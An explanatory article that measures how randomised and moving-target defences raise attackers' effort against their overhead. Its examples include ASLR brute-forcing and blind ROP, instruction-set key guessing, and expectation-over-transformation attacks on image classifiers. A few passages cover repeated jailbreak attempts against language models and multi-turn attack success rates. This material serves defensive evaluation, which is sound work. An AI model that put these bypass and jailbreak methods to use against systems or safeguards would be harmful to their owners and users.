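# Adaptive attackers against moving-target defences: search effort and defence overhead

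## Randomised defences, adaptive attackers and the two costs

A moving-target defence is a security measure that keeps changing some property of a system at random, so that attackers cannot rely on a fixed target. The property might be where a program's data sits in memory, a server's network address, the operating system under an application, or the way a machine-learning model processes its input. In *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2019) trace the idea to fault-tolerance research of the 1970s and date its rise under its present name to a US government research programme of 2009. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *moving target defense*, says the purpose is to increase attackers' uncertainty, shorten their window of opportunity and raise the costs of probing and attack.

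We can measure, at least in principle, both how much a moving-target defence increases an attacker's search effort and how much overhead it adds to every legitimate request. Whether the defence is worth running depends on both measurements, and on whether anyone would still carry out the attack given the extra effort.

Most computer systems are static. *Moving Target Techniques* (Okhravi, Streilein and Bauer, 2016) points out that the same copy of a popular program may run on millions of machines. An attacker can usually get a copy too, take it apart, and test an exploit on it repeatedly, approaching a real victim only once the exploit works. The defender sees none of the failed attempts. *A Theory for Understanding and Quantifying Moving Target Defense* (Zhuang, 2015) describes the attacker's advantage as time. An exploit that works on one machine also works on every identical one, so the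 effort of developing it is spread over all of them.

Random changes undermine this preparation, because an exploit built for one setting may fail when the setting changes. The best-known example is address randomisation, which puts a program's contents at unpredictable places in memory and comes with most modern operating systems.

The designer of a moving-target defence has to decide what to move, how to move it and when. Cho and colleagues compare such a defence to the shell game, in which a player loses track of a pea under three moving cups, but a real defence needs a vast number of possible settings so that the attacker can't try them all. If the system goes too long without re-randomisation (drawing a new random setting while the system is in use), an attacker has time to scan it and break in, but re-randomising too often uses resources when nobody is attacking and interrupts service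 to ordinary users.

Moving-target defences are a kind of randomised defence, meaning that their response to the same input depends on a random draw. Some draws last for hours or days, and an attacker may learn them in that time. Others last for a single request, as when an image classifier resizes each picture by a random factor before labelling it. Learning the factor from one request doesn't help with the next, but the attacker can send the picture again and hope for a more favourable factor.

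### The attacker knows everything except the draw

Cryptographers decided long ago that a defender should assume the attacker knows everything except the keys. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher system must remain secure even if the enemy steals it. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form of the principle, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys.

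In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the principle to machine learning. They allow the defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness for each input qualifies, provided the attacker knows its distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because anyone can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

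An adaptive attacker knows which defence the target runs and designs the attack around it, without knowing the current random draw. Against a randomised defence, the attacker can repeat an attempt until a favourable draw comes up, or average over many draws to recover a usable search direction, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) presents an early simulation of a simpler method, in which the attacker sends each probe several times and discards those that get inconsistent answers. This takes more probes, but the randomisation fails against any attacker willing to send them.

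In a hardware experiment reported in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) tested a defence with no randomness against an attacker who infers what kind of image a neighbour's chip is processing from fluctuations in its power supply. The trial defence replaced every pixel value according to a fixed, public table. At the strongest setting, one attacking model classified 45.5% of the disguised images correctly, and 56.5% after retraining on images put through the same table. The accuracy of the defender's own model of the same design fell from 79.7% to 23.5%. They conclude that a defence would have to be randomised or vary with the input to resist such adaptation.

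Adaptive testing is hard to do well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen published defences they examined, even though the designers of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. Any measurement of the effort needed to break a defence therefore reflects the best attack tried so far, and a better attack can only lower it.

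Knowledge of the model is separate from knowledge of the defence. A white-box attacker knows the model's design and its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. In between, NIST (2025) recognises gray-box attackers, who might know a model's architecture but not its parameters. An attacker who has read about a defence but can only send queries is also adaptive, although NIST classes adaptive attacks as white-box. Carlini and colleagues hold that even a black-box analysis should not count on the defence staying secret. White-box access does not help an attacker predict the random draw. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) give their attacker the network's weights and the defence, but only the distribution of the randomness.

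A white-box attacker can run most of the search on private hardware, where the defender can't see it, and send the target only the finished result. A black-box attacker has to search by querying the target, and each query adds effort and may alert the defender.

### From chance of success to cost per success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so $N$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, and

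$$P(\text{at least one success in } N) = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

A small chance of success per attempt adds up quickly over repeated attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each attempt succeeds with probability $p=0.01$, and 90 attempts bring the chance of at least one success to about 60%.

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the expected number of attempts up to and including the first success, $E$, is $1/p$. The attacker always makes one attempt, and with probability $1-p$ it fails and the attacker starts over, so $E = 1 + (1-p)E$, which gives $E = 1/p$. *Distillability of LLM Security Logic* (2025) reports experiments that estimate this number by sending an attack prompt to a language model up to 20 times and, if $k$ tries succeed, taking $20/k$. Zero successes give no estimate and do not show that the prompt is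 harmless. With $p=0.14$, all 20 tries would fail about one time in twenty.

An average is also a poor guide to what an attacker should set aside. With $p=0.05$ the expected number of attempts is 20, but an attacker who stops after 20 has only a 64% chance of having succeeded. To reach a chance $q$, the attacker needs

$$N = \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

attempts, rounded up.

Attempts differ in price, so counting them is not enough. Nguyen and colleagues note that helper models, gradient calculations and longer responses all add computation that a count of responses leaves out. A more general measure is cost per success:

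$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{average effort per goal}}{\text{attack success rate}}.$$

Attacker effort can be measured in money, computing time or inference calls, where an inference call is one run of a model on one input. The attack success rate is the share of attack goals achieved within a stated limit on the number of queries. Average effort has to include failed goals, since the attacker spent effort on those as well.

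If every attempt takes effort $c$ and the attacker stops at the first success, the average number of attempts per goal is $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$ and the success rate is $1-(1-p)^N$. The effort per success is therefore $c/p$, whatever the budget $N$. If the measured effort per success changes with the budget, some assumption of this simple model is wrong, most likely that all attempts have the same $p$.

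The attack-cost ratio is the attacker's expected cost per success with the defence, divided by the cost without it. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) use the same quantity in *TRACE*, under the name Defense Robustness Index. Their defence trains a language model to reason about where a conversation is heading before answering, and is not randomised. It cut the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks from 74.9% to 14.5%. If attackers had spent the same effort per goal with and without the defence, that drop alone would give a ratio of about 5.2.

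The overhead ratio is the resources the defender uses to serve a legitimate request with the defence, divided by the resources used without it. A ratio of 1 means the defence adds no overhead.

### An invented example

Take a defence that cuts $p$ from 0.20 to 0.05 and doubles the inference calls behind each request, from one to two.

| | Without defence | With defence | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
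| Calls per request | 1 | 2 | 2 (overhead ratio) |
| Expected attempts per success | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| Expected calls per success | 5 | 40 | 8 (attack-cost ratio) |
| Attempts for a 95% chance | 14 | 59 | 4.2 |
| Calls for a 95% chance | 14 | 118 | 8.4 |

The defence multiplies an attacker's calls per success by eight, from 5 to 40, and doubles the defender's calls per request, but these ratios apply to very different volumes. A service with a million legitimate requests a day makes a million extra calls a day, while an attacker needs 35 extra calls for each success. Attackers would need some 28,600 successes a day before their extra calls matched the defender's. The defence may still be worthwhile, since a single success might do enormous damage. However, the eightfold increase is a poor guide to practicality without the starting number of calls. Most attackers can easily make 40 calls, whereas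 an increase from five million to forty million might well deter some of them.

An attacker with a private copy of the model runs all 40 calls, while one using a hosted service sends 20 requests and the provider's machines run the calls. If the provider charges per request and keeps its price unchanged, the attacker's bill rises fourfold rather than eightfold, and the provider absorbs the rest of the added cost.

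The defender's overhead includes more than inference calls, and computation alone varies enormously between defences. *MOAT* (2026) compares random image transformations that add only 7 million arithmetic operations with a defence that cleans each image using a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. The cleaning adds 594 billion operations, or 482 times the work of the small classifier it protects. The overhead ratio for that classifier is therefore barely above 1 with the transformations and about 483 with the cleaning.

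Extra steps can also delay the user, even where computing power is cheap. A model that sees randomly altered inputs may lose accuracy on honest ones, and restoring it may take retraining, a large expense that arises once per model version rather than with every request. Upkeep is harder to estimate. Okhravi and colleagues describe systems that move an application between operating systems while it runs, which must transfer open files, user input and network connections in real time. Where a monitor runs two variants of a program side by side and compares them, they put the performance overhead at twofold or more, which is tolerable for one or two critical applications but probably not for everything on a machine.

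A single ratio cannot capture all of this. In particular, there is no natural way to convert lost accuracy into computing time, so it needs to be reported alongside the overhead ratio.

### Where the arithmetic can fail

The formulas assume that every goal is equally hard. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead lets $p$ vary between requests according to a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). The chance of at least one success then depends on whether the attempts target one request or many. Suppose half of all goals have $p=0.10$ and the other half are impossible. The average is still 0.05, as in the example, but 59 attempts per goal achieve about 50% of the goals instead of 95%, and more attempts would add almost nothing.

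Independence is the more important assumption, and it can fail in either direction. If the random setting stays the same between attempts, an identical retry may fail for the same reason. An attacker who learns from failure does better than the formula. *COGNITION* (2025) prices AI attacks on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, by multiplying the cost of a model call by the expected number of attempts. It applies this calculation only to solvers that retry without learning, and separately tests a solver that remembers its earlier answers and whether they passed. Attackers can also learn across random changes. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) considers attackers who feed false measurements to a system whose defender keeps changing its configuration. The more past measurements the attacker had collected, the less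 often the system's checks caught the false data. The decline was steepest for a defence that chose its changes by cost and benefit, and more varied changes left the attacker less to reuse.

Finally, $1/p$ applies only if the attacker can keep trying until an attempt succeeds, and many systems can lock an account, slow down requests or raise an alarm. With a limit of five attempts, the defence in the example cuts the attacker's chance of success from 67% to 23%. With no limit, any $p$ above zero eventually leads to success, and randomness may even help the attacker. If a filter blocks a given input 95% of the time, an attacker who keeps resubmitting it will eventually get it through, whereas a fixed filter that blocks it once will block it every time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) supports this objection with experiments. For the defences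 it covers, replacing the random version with a deterministic one did not reduce robustness.

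## Randomised memory addresses and brute-force guessing

A running program keeps its instructions and data at numbered locations in memory, called addresses. Many attacks use a bug to overwrite some of that memory and make the program jump to code the attacker has chosen, which requires knowing the code's address. When every machine loaded a program at the same addresses, anyone could find them by looking in their own copy of the program.

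Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) moves the main areas of memory by a random distance each time a program starts. These areas include the stack (working data for functions in progress), the heap (data the program requests as it runs) and the shared libraries (standard code that many programs use). A jump to a wrong address usually crashes the program. The PaX project wrote the first version for Linux in the early 2000s. Most Linux distributions now switch it on by default, according to Ubuntu's *Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR)*.

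Standard ASLR moves each area of memory as a block, so an attacker who knows one address in a library can work out all the others in it. The layout stays the same until the program restarts.

### Guessing a 16-bit layout

*On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham, Page and colleagues, 2004) measured how long an attacker would need to guess the memory layout of an Apache web server on 32-bit Linux. The server was given a bug modelled on a real one. PaX placed the libraries at one of 65,536 equally likely positions (16 bits of entropy) and the stack at one of 2^24. A conventional attack needs both positions, which means searching 40 bits if the attacker has to guess them together and about 25 if the attacker can guess them one at a time. Shacham and colleagues designed an attack that needs only the library position, so they had 16 bits to search.

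Apache handles connections through child processes, which inherit their parent's memory layout. A wrong guess crashes one child, and the parent starts another with the same layout. The attacker can therefore rule out that position and try the next.

Over ten trials the attack took 216 seconds on average, with a range from 29 to 810. Ten trials give only a rough average. At a constant rate of guessing, a run of 810 seconds would imply a long-run average of at least 405, so either the rate varied or the attackers were lucky. ASLR raises the number of requests needed from one to about 33,000 on average, but the attack is still practical because it takes only a few minutes and 6.4 megabytes of network traffic.

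### Redrawing the layout at most doubles the work

Shacham and colleagues calculated how much changing the layout more often could help against guessing. Let the layout have $n$ bits of entropy, so that one of $N = 2^n$ equally likely positions is correct.

If the layout stays fixed, the attacker never needs to try the same position twice. This is sampling without replacement. The chance that the first $t-1$ probes fail and probe $t$ succeeds is

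$$\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{N-2}{N-1}\cdots\frac{N-t+1}{N-t+2}\cdot\frac{1}{N-t+1}=\frac{1}{N}.$$

Everything cancels except $1/N$, so the correct guess is equally likely to come at any point in the search. The average number of probes is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}t=\frac{N+1}{2}=\frac{2^n+1}{2}.$$

If the defender draws a new layout after every probe, the attacker learns nothing from earlier failures. Each probe succeeds with probability $p = 1/N$, so the attacker needs $1/p = 2^n$ probes on average. Redrawing more than once between probes does not change this average, so no schedule can do better against pure guessing.

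With 16 bits of entropy, re-randomisation raises the average number of probes from 32,768 to 65,536. Adding one bit of entropy has the same effect, and each further bit doubles the number again. Shacham and colleagues concluded that designers should concentrate on entropy.

The factor of two applies to the average number of probes. An attacker who wants a 95% chance of success needs about 62,000 probes against a fixed layout and 196,000 against one that changes every time, roughly three times as many. By probe 65,536, the attacker is certain to have succeeded against a fixed layout but still has a 37% chance of having failed against a changing one. Even with these larger differences, a 16-bit layout is too small to stop brute-force guessing.

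### Forty bits and crash detection

The 32-bit machines of 2004 had little room for more entropy. Twelve of the 32 address bits locate data within a page (the unit in which the system manages memory), and PaX left another four unrandomised to avoid breaking up the address space. Randomising those four too would have given 20 bits of entropy and made the attack take sixteen times as long, about an hour.

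Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to make brute-force guessing impractical. They estimated that such machines would have at least 40 bits available for randomisation, and that an online search of this size would probably be noticed. The table scales up their 216-second average to show how long such a search would take.

| Entropy | Average probes, fixed layout | Average probes, redrawn after each | Time with fixed layout |
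|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 bits | 32,768 | 65,536 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 bits | 524,288 | 1.05 million | 58 minutes |
| 28 bits | 134 million | 268 million | 10 days |
| 40 bits | 550 billion | 1.1 trillion | 115 years |

At about 200 bytes of traffic per probe, the 40-bit search would also send roughly 110 terabytes to the server. However, 40 bits was an estimate of how much designers could randomise. A decade later, *On the Challenges of Effective Movement* (Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues, 2014) reported that 64-bit Linux randomised 28 bits for libraries, 22 for the stack and 13 for the heap.

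The PaX developers also suggested countering guessing by watching for crashes and reacting to them. Shacham and colleagues raised several objections. An administrator who gets an alert can hardly diagnose the problem within 216 seconds. A monitor that shuts the server down automatically lets anyone with a crash bug take the site offline. The monitor also cannot easily distinguish a harmless crash from a dangerous one. Apache's own developers once announced that a flaw could do no more than crash 32-bit servers, but retracted this when a working exploit appeared. Blocking the source of the crashes fails against an attacker who controls hundreds of thousands of hijacked machines and uses each one once.

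They also considered a monitor that reacts to ten crashes in a minute, and pointed out that an attacker could make nine guesses a minute without triggering it. But at that rate, the average 16-bit search would take two and a half days instead of under four minutes, and a 28-bit search would take 28 years. Rate limits therefore look much more effective when the addresses have enough entropy.

### Five kinds of attack

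Attackers have options other than guessing the whole layout. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, divide attacks on randomised systems into five classes and work out how much protection re-randomisation adds against each.

| Class | What the attacker does | Effect of re-randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Uses only what the defence leaves unchanged | None |
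| Deputy | Gets the program itself to apply the secret transformation to the attacker's input | None |
| Brute force and entropy reduction | Guesses the setting, or arranges for many settings to serve equally well | At most doubles the expected time |
| Probing | Makes the program reveal the setting, then attacks | Helps if the change comes between the two steps |
| Incremental | Learns the setting in pieces over many probes | Can help a great deal |

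Early versions of ASLR were easy to circumvent because they left much of a program's memory at fixed addresses. Mac OS X Snow Leopard randomised its libraries but not the stack, the heap or the program's own code. Windows 7 and Ubuntu randomised a program's own code only if its developers had chosen a particular compiler option. Ubuntu used that option only for programs it considered critical to security, partly because it slowed programs noticeably on 32-bit processors. If an attack needs only the fixed part of memory, the attack-cost ratio is 1, however many bits of randomness protect the rest.

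Some attacks still work even when every area of memory is moved to a random address. Moving a whole area does not change the distances within it, so an attacker may be able to corrupt data that sits a known distance from where the bug lets them write. Other attacks don't involve addresses. If a website passes a visitor's text to its database as a command, the visitor can misuse the database wherever the program is in memory.

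Entropy reduction makes the $n$ in the formulas smaller than the designer intended. If 128 neighbouring positions work equally well for the attacker, the search shrinks by up to seven bits. Evans and colleagues describe attacks on web browsers that fill much of the memory with copies of the attacker's code, so that a jump to a random address is likely to land on one. These attacks often work at the first attempt, and redrawing the layout helps little when most layouts suit the attacker.

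### A four-byte key, one byte at a time

Re-randomisation helps most against incremental attacks. Evans and colleagues give an example from instruction-set randomisation, which scrambles a program's machine instructions with a secret key and unscrambles each one just before it runs. If an attacker inserts code without knowing the key, the unscrambling turns it into nonsense.

A four-byte key has $2^{32}$ possible values, so guessing all of it at once would take about 2.1 billion probes on average. In some designs, though, the attacker can test one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values and takes 128.5 probes on average. Because the bytes are searched separately, their probe counts add rather than multiply, and the whole key takes about 514 probes on average and never more than 1,024.

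Suppose the defender draws a new key every $m$ probes, so that the attacker has to start again. The attack succeeds within one interval if the probes needed for the four bytes total $m$ or fewer. There are $256^4$ equally likely combinations of positions for the four correct values. For $m$ up to 256, each way of choosing four of the $m$ probes to be the successful ones corresponds to exactly one combination that fits, so

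$$P(m)=\frac{\binom{m}{4}}{256^4}.$$

The average number of probes is then close to $m/P(m)$. The last column below assumes 150 probes a second, which is roughly the rate of the Apache attack if it took the expected 32,768 probes.

| New key every | Chance of success per interval | Average probes | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never | – | 514 | 3.4 seconds |
| 100 probes | 1 in 1,095 | 110,000 | 12 minutes |
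| 50 probes | 1 in 18,600 | 930,000 | 1.7 hours |
| 25 probes | 1 in 340,000 | 8.5 million | 16 hours |

Evans and colleagues call redrawing the key every 50 or 100 probes ineffective, because the attacker's chance of success soon passes 90%. With a new key every 100 probes, reaching 90% takes about 250,000 probes, or 28 minutes at this pace. That is a short time for a determined attacker, but hundreds of times longer than the attack takes against a fixed key.

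They thought that redrawing every 25 network messages would generally add too much overhead. However, in their own experiments on instruction-set keys, redrawing every 100 milliseconds added an average overhead of only 14% (an overhead ratio of 1.14). At 150 probes a second, 15 probes fit into each interval, and the formula gives an average attack time of about three and a half days.

The protection from redrawing addresses on a timer depends heavily on the attacker's speed. At 1,000 probes a second, 100 fit into each interval and the attack takes less than two minutes on average. This roughly sevenfold increase in speed shortens the attack by a factor of nearly 3,000, because the chance of success per interval grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of probes. A defender who redraws on a timer therefore also needs to limit the rate of probing.

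Redrawing the key after each crash avoids this problem. Hobson and colleagues note that RISE, an implementation of instruction-set randomisation, does this. If every wrong guess causes a crash, the attacker has to guess all four bytes correctly in succession, which brings the search back to about 4.3 billion probes. Changing the key adds overhead only after a crash. However, an attacker may find a way to test guesses without causing a crash, so Evans and colleagues favour combining timed changes with changes triggered by events.

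They also suggest combining defences so that the attacker has to break both at once. With 24 bits of address randomisation and a key that the attacker can test in 8-bit pieces, guessing even the first piece would take a 32-bit search, because a wrong address hides whether the key guess was right. If the attacker can test the address on its own, most of this benefit disappears.

### Blind attacks on 64-bit servers

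Randomised addresses, like keys, are easier to guess if an attacker can test them in pieces. Bittau, Belay and colleagues demonstrated this on 64-bit Linux in *Hacking Blind*. Their attack builds on return-oriented programming, which assembles an attack from fragments of code already present in the target program. Normally the attacker needs a copy of the program to find these fragments. The blind version finds them remotely by observing only whether the server crashes after each request.

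The attack begins by recovering a stored address one byte at a time. This takes about 640 requests on average, or 128 for each of five bytes, whereas guessing all 28 random bits at once would take 134 million. On 32-bit Linux, the bytewise method takes about 512 requests. The move to 64-bit machines therefore multiplied the requests needed for full guessing by about 4,000, but increased those needed for bytewise guessing by only 25%.

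Bittau and colleagues automated the attack and tried it on three servers: the web server nginx with a real flaw from 2013, the database MySQL with a flawed encryption library, and a colleague's private program whose code they had not seen. They gained control of each within 4,000 requests and 20 minutes, and of nginx in one minute.

The attack works only if the server replaces a crashed process with one that has the same layout. If ASLR covers the whole program and the server draws a new layout after each crash, the attacker has to guess the whole layout at once. That takes 268 million requests on average, about 420,000 times as many as the bytewise method. Dan Boneh is an author of both this paper and the one that put the benefit of re-randomisation at a factor of two, and the results are compatible. Redrawing the layout at most doubles the work for an attacker who already has to guess all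 of it at once, but can add far more work for one who could otherwise guess it byte by byte.

Many servers create a new process by copying an existing one, so they have to load the program again to get a fresh memory layout. Bittau and colleagues recommend reloading after every crash, or at least changing the secret values that guard the stack more often. They are less enthusiastic about delaying the restart. A 30-second delay would stretch the fastest version of their nginx attack, which takes 1,000 requests, to about eight hours, but a small site might not notice an attack that ran overnight. The delay would also make it easier to knock a server offline with an ordinary crash bug.

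### Leaked addresses

Some bugs let an outsider read memory as well as write to it. An attacker who reads one library address can calculate the others and has nothing left to guess. Timing differences can also reveal the layout. ASLR normally randomises the layout only when the program loads, so a leaked address stays valid until the program restarts. Evans and colleagues observe that an automated attack can follow the leak within two network round trips, so the layout would have to change very quickly to help.

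*HAVE* (2026) reports separate experiments on guessing and leaking addresses. With all the tested protections on, an attack without a leak failed in each of 100 trials. This only shows that its success rate is below about 3.7%, and the true rate could be millions of times lower. An attack through a bug that reveals an address still succeeded 33% of the time. The protections increased the time it took nearly eightfold, from 9.1 to 71.2 milliseconds, which is still too short to matter to an attacker.

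### Address randomisation in 2025 and 2026

ASLR remains in use despite these attacks partly because it adds so little overhead. *LIPPEN* (2026), which proposes encrypting the addresses a program stores, lists conventional ASLR as needing no extra memory and no changes to program files. Developers are still adding it to systems that lack it. In *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization*, Wollman and Hastings (2026) added it to OSv, a minimal operating system that runs a single application and previously had nearly the same memory layout every time it started. They report that the change added very little complexity. With an overhead ratio close to 1, ASLR is worth having even if it stops only the less capable attackers.

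*The Illusion of Randomness* (2024) compared the major desktop systems and found that Linux generally randomised well, while Windows and macOS often randomised program code and libraries poorly. It also found that Linux libraries had lost entropy since the 2022 release of version 5.18 of the kernel, the core of the operating system. To improve speed, that version began placing large files at multiples of 2 megabytes instead of 4 kilobytes, and the standard C library had grown large enough to be affected. This cut the randomness of the library's address from 28 bits to 19 on 64-bit machines. At the pace of the 2004 Apache attack, searching a fixed 19-bit layout would take about half an hour on average. Ubuntu has since raised its entropy setting to compensate.

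The kernel has its own version of ASLR, which chooses a random location at startup. *SoK* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 public exploits against the Linux kernel. Of these, 33 had to get past address randomisation to reuse kernel code, and all 33 did. Leaks are the usual way to do this. The sample was made up of working exploits, so the result doesn't estimate how often attackers succeed, but it does suggest that people who write kernel exploits treat leaks as routine.

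Hu and colleagues also describe a defence that shifts the kernel's stack on every system call (a program's request to the kernel). A much faster schedule is hard to imagine, but the shift has only five bits of entropy, which gives 32 possible positions. An attacker needs 32 attempts on average to guess the right one, compared with 16.5 if the position never changed. The attacker can keep trying unless the administrator has set the kernel to halt the machine after an error.

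New ways to leak addresses keep appearing. Red Hot Cyber's *Google Project Zero Researcher Reveals How to Bypass ASLR* (2025) describes one for macOS and iOS that needs neither memory corruption nor timing measurements. The method seems to apply to services that unpack untrusted data, repack it and send it back.

In October 2026, researchers and attackers tried to exploit two flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites, known together as PHP2Shell. The security researcher AndrewMohawk (2026) could trigger both flaws, but ASLR hid the addresses inside a server's PHP process that were needed to run commands on it. *Picking apart PHP2Shell* explains how the flaws could leak those addresses. *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by 23 October, researchers at the security company VulnCheck had got past ASLR and the operators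 of a network of hijacked machines were trying to use the flaws. Nobody had yet confirmed a successful break-in. ASLR may have delayed attackers, although break-ins can also take a while to be discovered.

An attacker who guesses addresses has to repeat the search on every target, whereas a method for leaking them takes effort to develop once and then needs very few requests per target. AI has made such methods cheaper to develop. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had built working exploits for 948 separate flaws in the Linux kernel, each giving full control of the machine, at about $1,280 per flaw. That price covers the whole exploit, so any work needed to get past randomised addresses cost less than that.

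## Randomly transformed images and attacks that average

An attacker who guesses a memory address wrongly usually learns only that the guess was wrong, but one with a copy of an image classifier can calculate how to improve a failed attempt. Randomly transforming the image makes that calculation less accurate, though the attacker can restore the accuracy by averaging over many random transformations.

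### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. In images, the alteration is usually too small for a person to notice. Researchers limit its size, most often by capping how much any one pixel's value may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a common limit is 8 in either direction, written 8/255, or about 3% of the range.

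White-box attackers find these alterations using gradients of the loss, a number that measures how badly the model has classified an image. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and how steeply. Computing it requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, which together take about as much computation as three inference calls.

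The standard attack, projected gradient descent, changes the image in small steps:

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi\big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is the image after $i$ steps, $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss at that image and $\alpha$ is the step size. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel moves by the same amount, up or down. The function $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has gone past the limit back to the limit.

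This attack is very effective against ordinary classifiers. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, report that one such classifier labelled 95% of unaltered images correctly but none of the attacked ones. They note that ten steps normally get close to the best known result against a model without randomness.

### What a random transformation does to the gradient

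A natural defence is to change each image at random before classifying it. One well-known version enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. This allows 12,528 settings, which is less than 14 bits of entropy. The defence draws a new setting for every request, so the attacker cannot know which one will be applied to the finished image.

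An attacker can avoid the thousands of attempts needed to guess the setting by finding an alteration that misleads the classifier under nearly all settings. Such an alteration is hard to find because the gradient computed under one setting shows how to mislead the classifier under that setting, and another setting may give quite a different gradient. The attacker wants the average gradient over all settings, and each single-setting gradient is a noisy estimate of it.

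Suppose that the gradient for one pixel varies between draws according to a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. A single draw then gives the correct sign only 58% of the time.

### Expectation over transformation, step by step

EOT replaces the single draw with an average. The attacker knows the distribution of the transformations and can therefore produce as many draws as needed on private hardware:

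1. Draw $K$ random transformations from the same distribution as the defence.
2. Apply each one to the current image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's original pixels.
3. Average the $K$ gradients.
4. Move the image one step in the direction of the average, and bring any pixel that has gone too far back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until $T$ steps are complete.

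The method works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla f(t(x))\big],$$

where $t$ is a random transformation and $f$ is the score the attacker wants to change. The whole attack costs about $K \times T$ gradient computations. *Stochastic Security* (2020) reports that researchers typically use around 10 to 30 samples per step, and warns that an attack with too few samples does not give a fair test of a randomised defence.

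If the draws are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $K$ draws has variance $\sigma^2/K$ and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$. In the example, averaging 25 draws cuts the standard deviation from 5 to 1 and raises the chance of a correct sign from 58% to 84%. If the defender doubles the standard deviation of each draw to 10, the attacker needs four times as many draws, or 100, to reach the same 84%. In the memory attacks, by contrast, each added bit of entropy doubled the guesses, so a defender could make the search impractical with a couple of dozen more bits. To multiply the samples by a million, the noise would have to grow about a thousandfold, and the model would stop recognising ordinary images long before that.

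### The defences broken in 2018

Athalye and colleagues brought EOT into general use for testing defences. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients being hard to compute or follow, and the attacks got past six of these completely and the other partially.

Three of the seven defences depended heavily on randomness. The designers of the resizing defence had tried an attack that averaged over a small, fixed set of settings, and the classifier still labelled 32.8% of images correctly. They dismissed an attack over many more settings as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced the accuracy to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the image misled the classifier in all ten random draws. Accuracy also fell to zero for a defence that classified random crops of each image and for one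 that switched off randomly chosen neurons. The attack on the neuron defence used only ten samples per step. The designers of that defence had tested it with a single gradient step based on a single draw.

The other four kept 0%, 5%, 9% and 55% accuracy, though on different datasets, and the last figure was partly due to flaws in the defence that also hindered the attack. The two defences that did not obstruct gradients both used adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. The better one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, and used no randomness when classifying.

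Athalye and colleagues also argue that a defence is not more robust just because attacks on it are slower, even if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one. This seems right for most white-box attackers, since they search in private. It is less convincing when an attacker has to produce the image live or needs a new one for each of a million victims.

Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, measured how much randomness slows the attacks. They attacked 100 photographs and counted the steps needed for the classifier to assign 60% probability to a wrong label chosen by the attacker. Without randomness, the attack reached 80% in fewer than 20 steps. When they doubled the noise, the number of steps needed to reach 60% rose from 45 to 140 for one defence and from 35 to 100 for another. Both increases are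 about threefold, a little below the fourfold increase expected from the variance formula. The alterations also had to be larger. Sharad and colleagues conclude that randomness makes the attacker's task "moderately harder" and may be sufficient when time is short, but that none of the defences could stop a white-box attacker.

### More steps instead of more samples

An attacker with a fixed computing budget has to choose between more samples per step and more steps. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated earlier attacks using one random draw per step ($K=1$).

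| Defence | Gradients with EOT | Success | Gradients with one draw per step | Success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random switching-off of neurons | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

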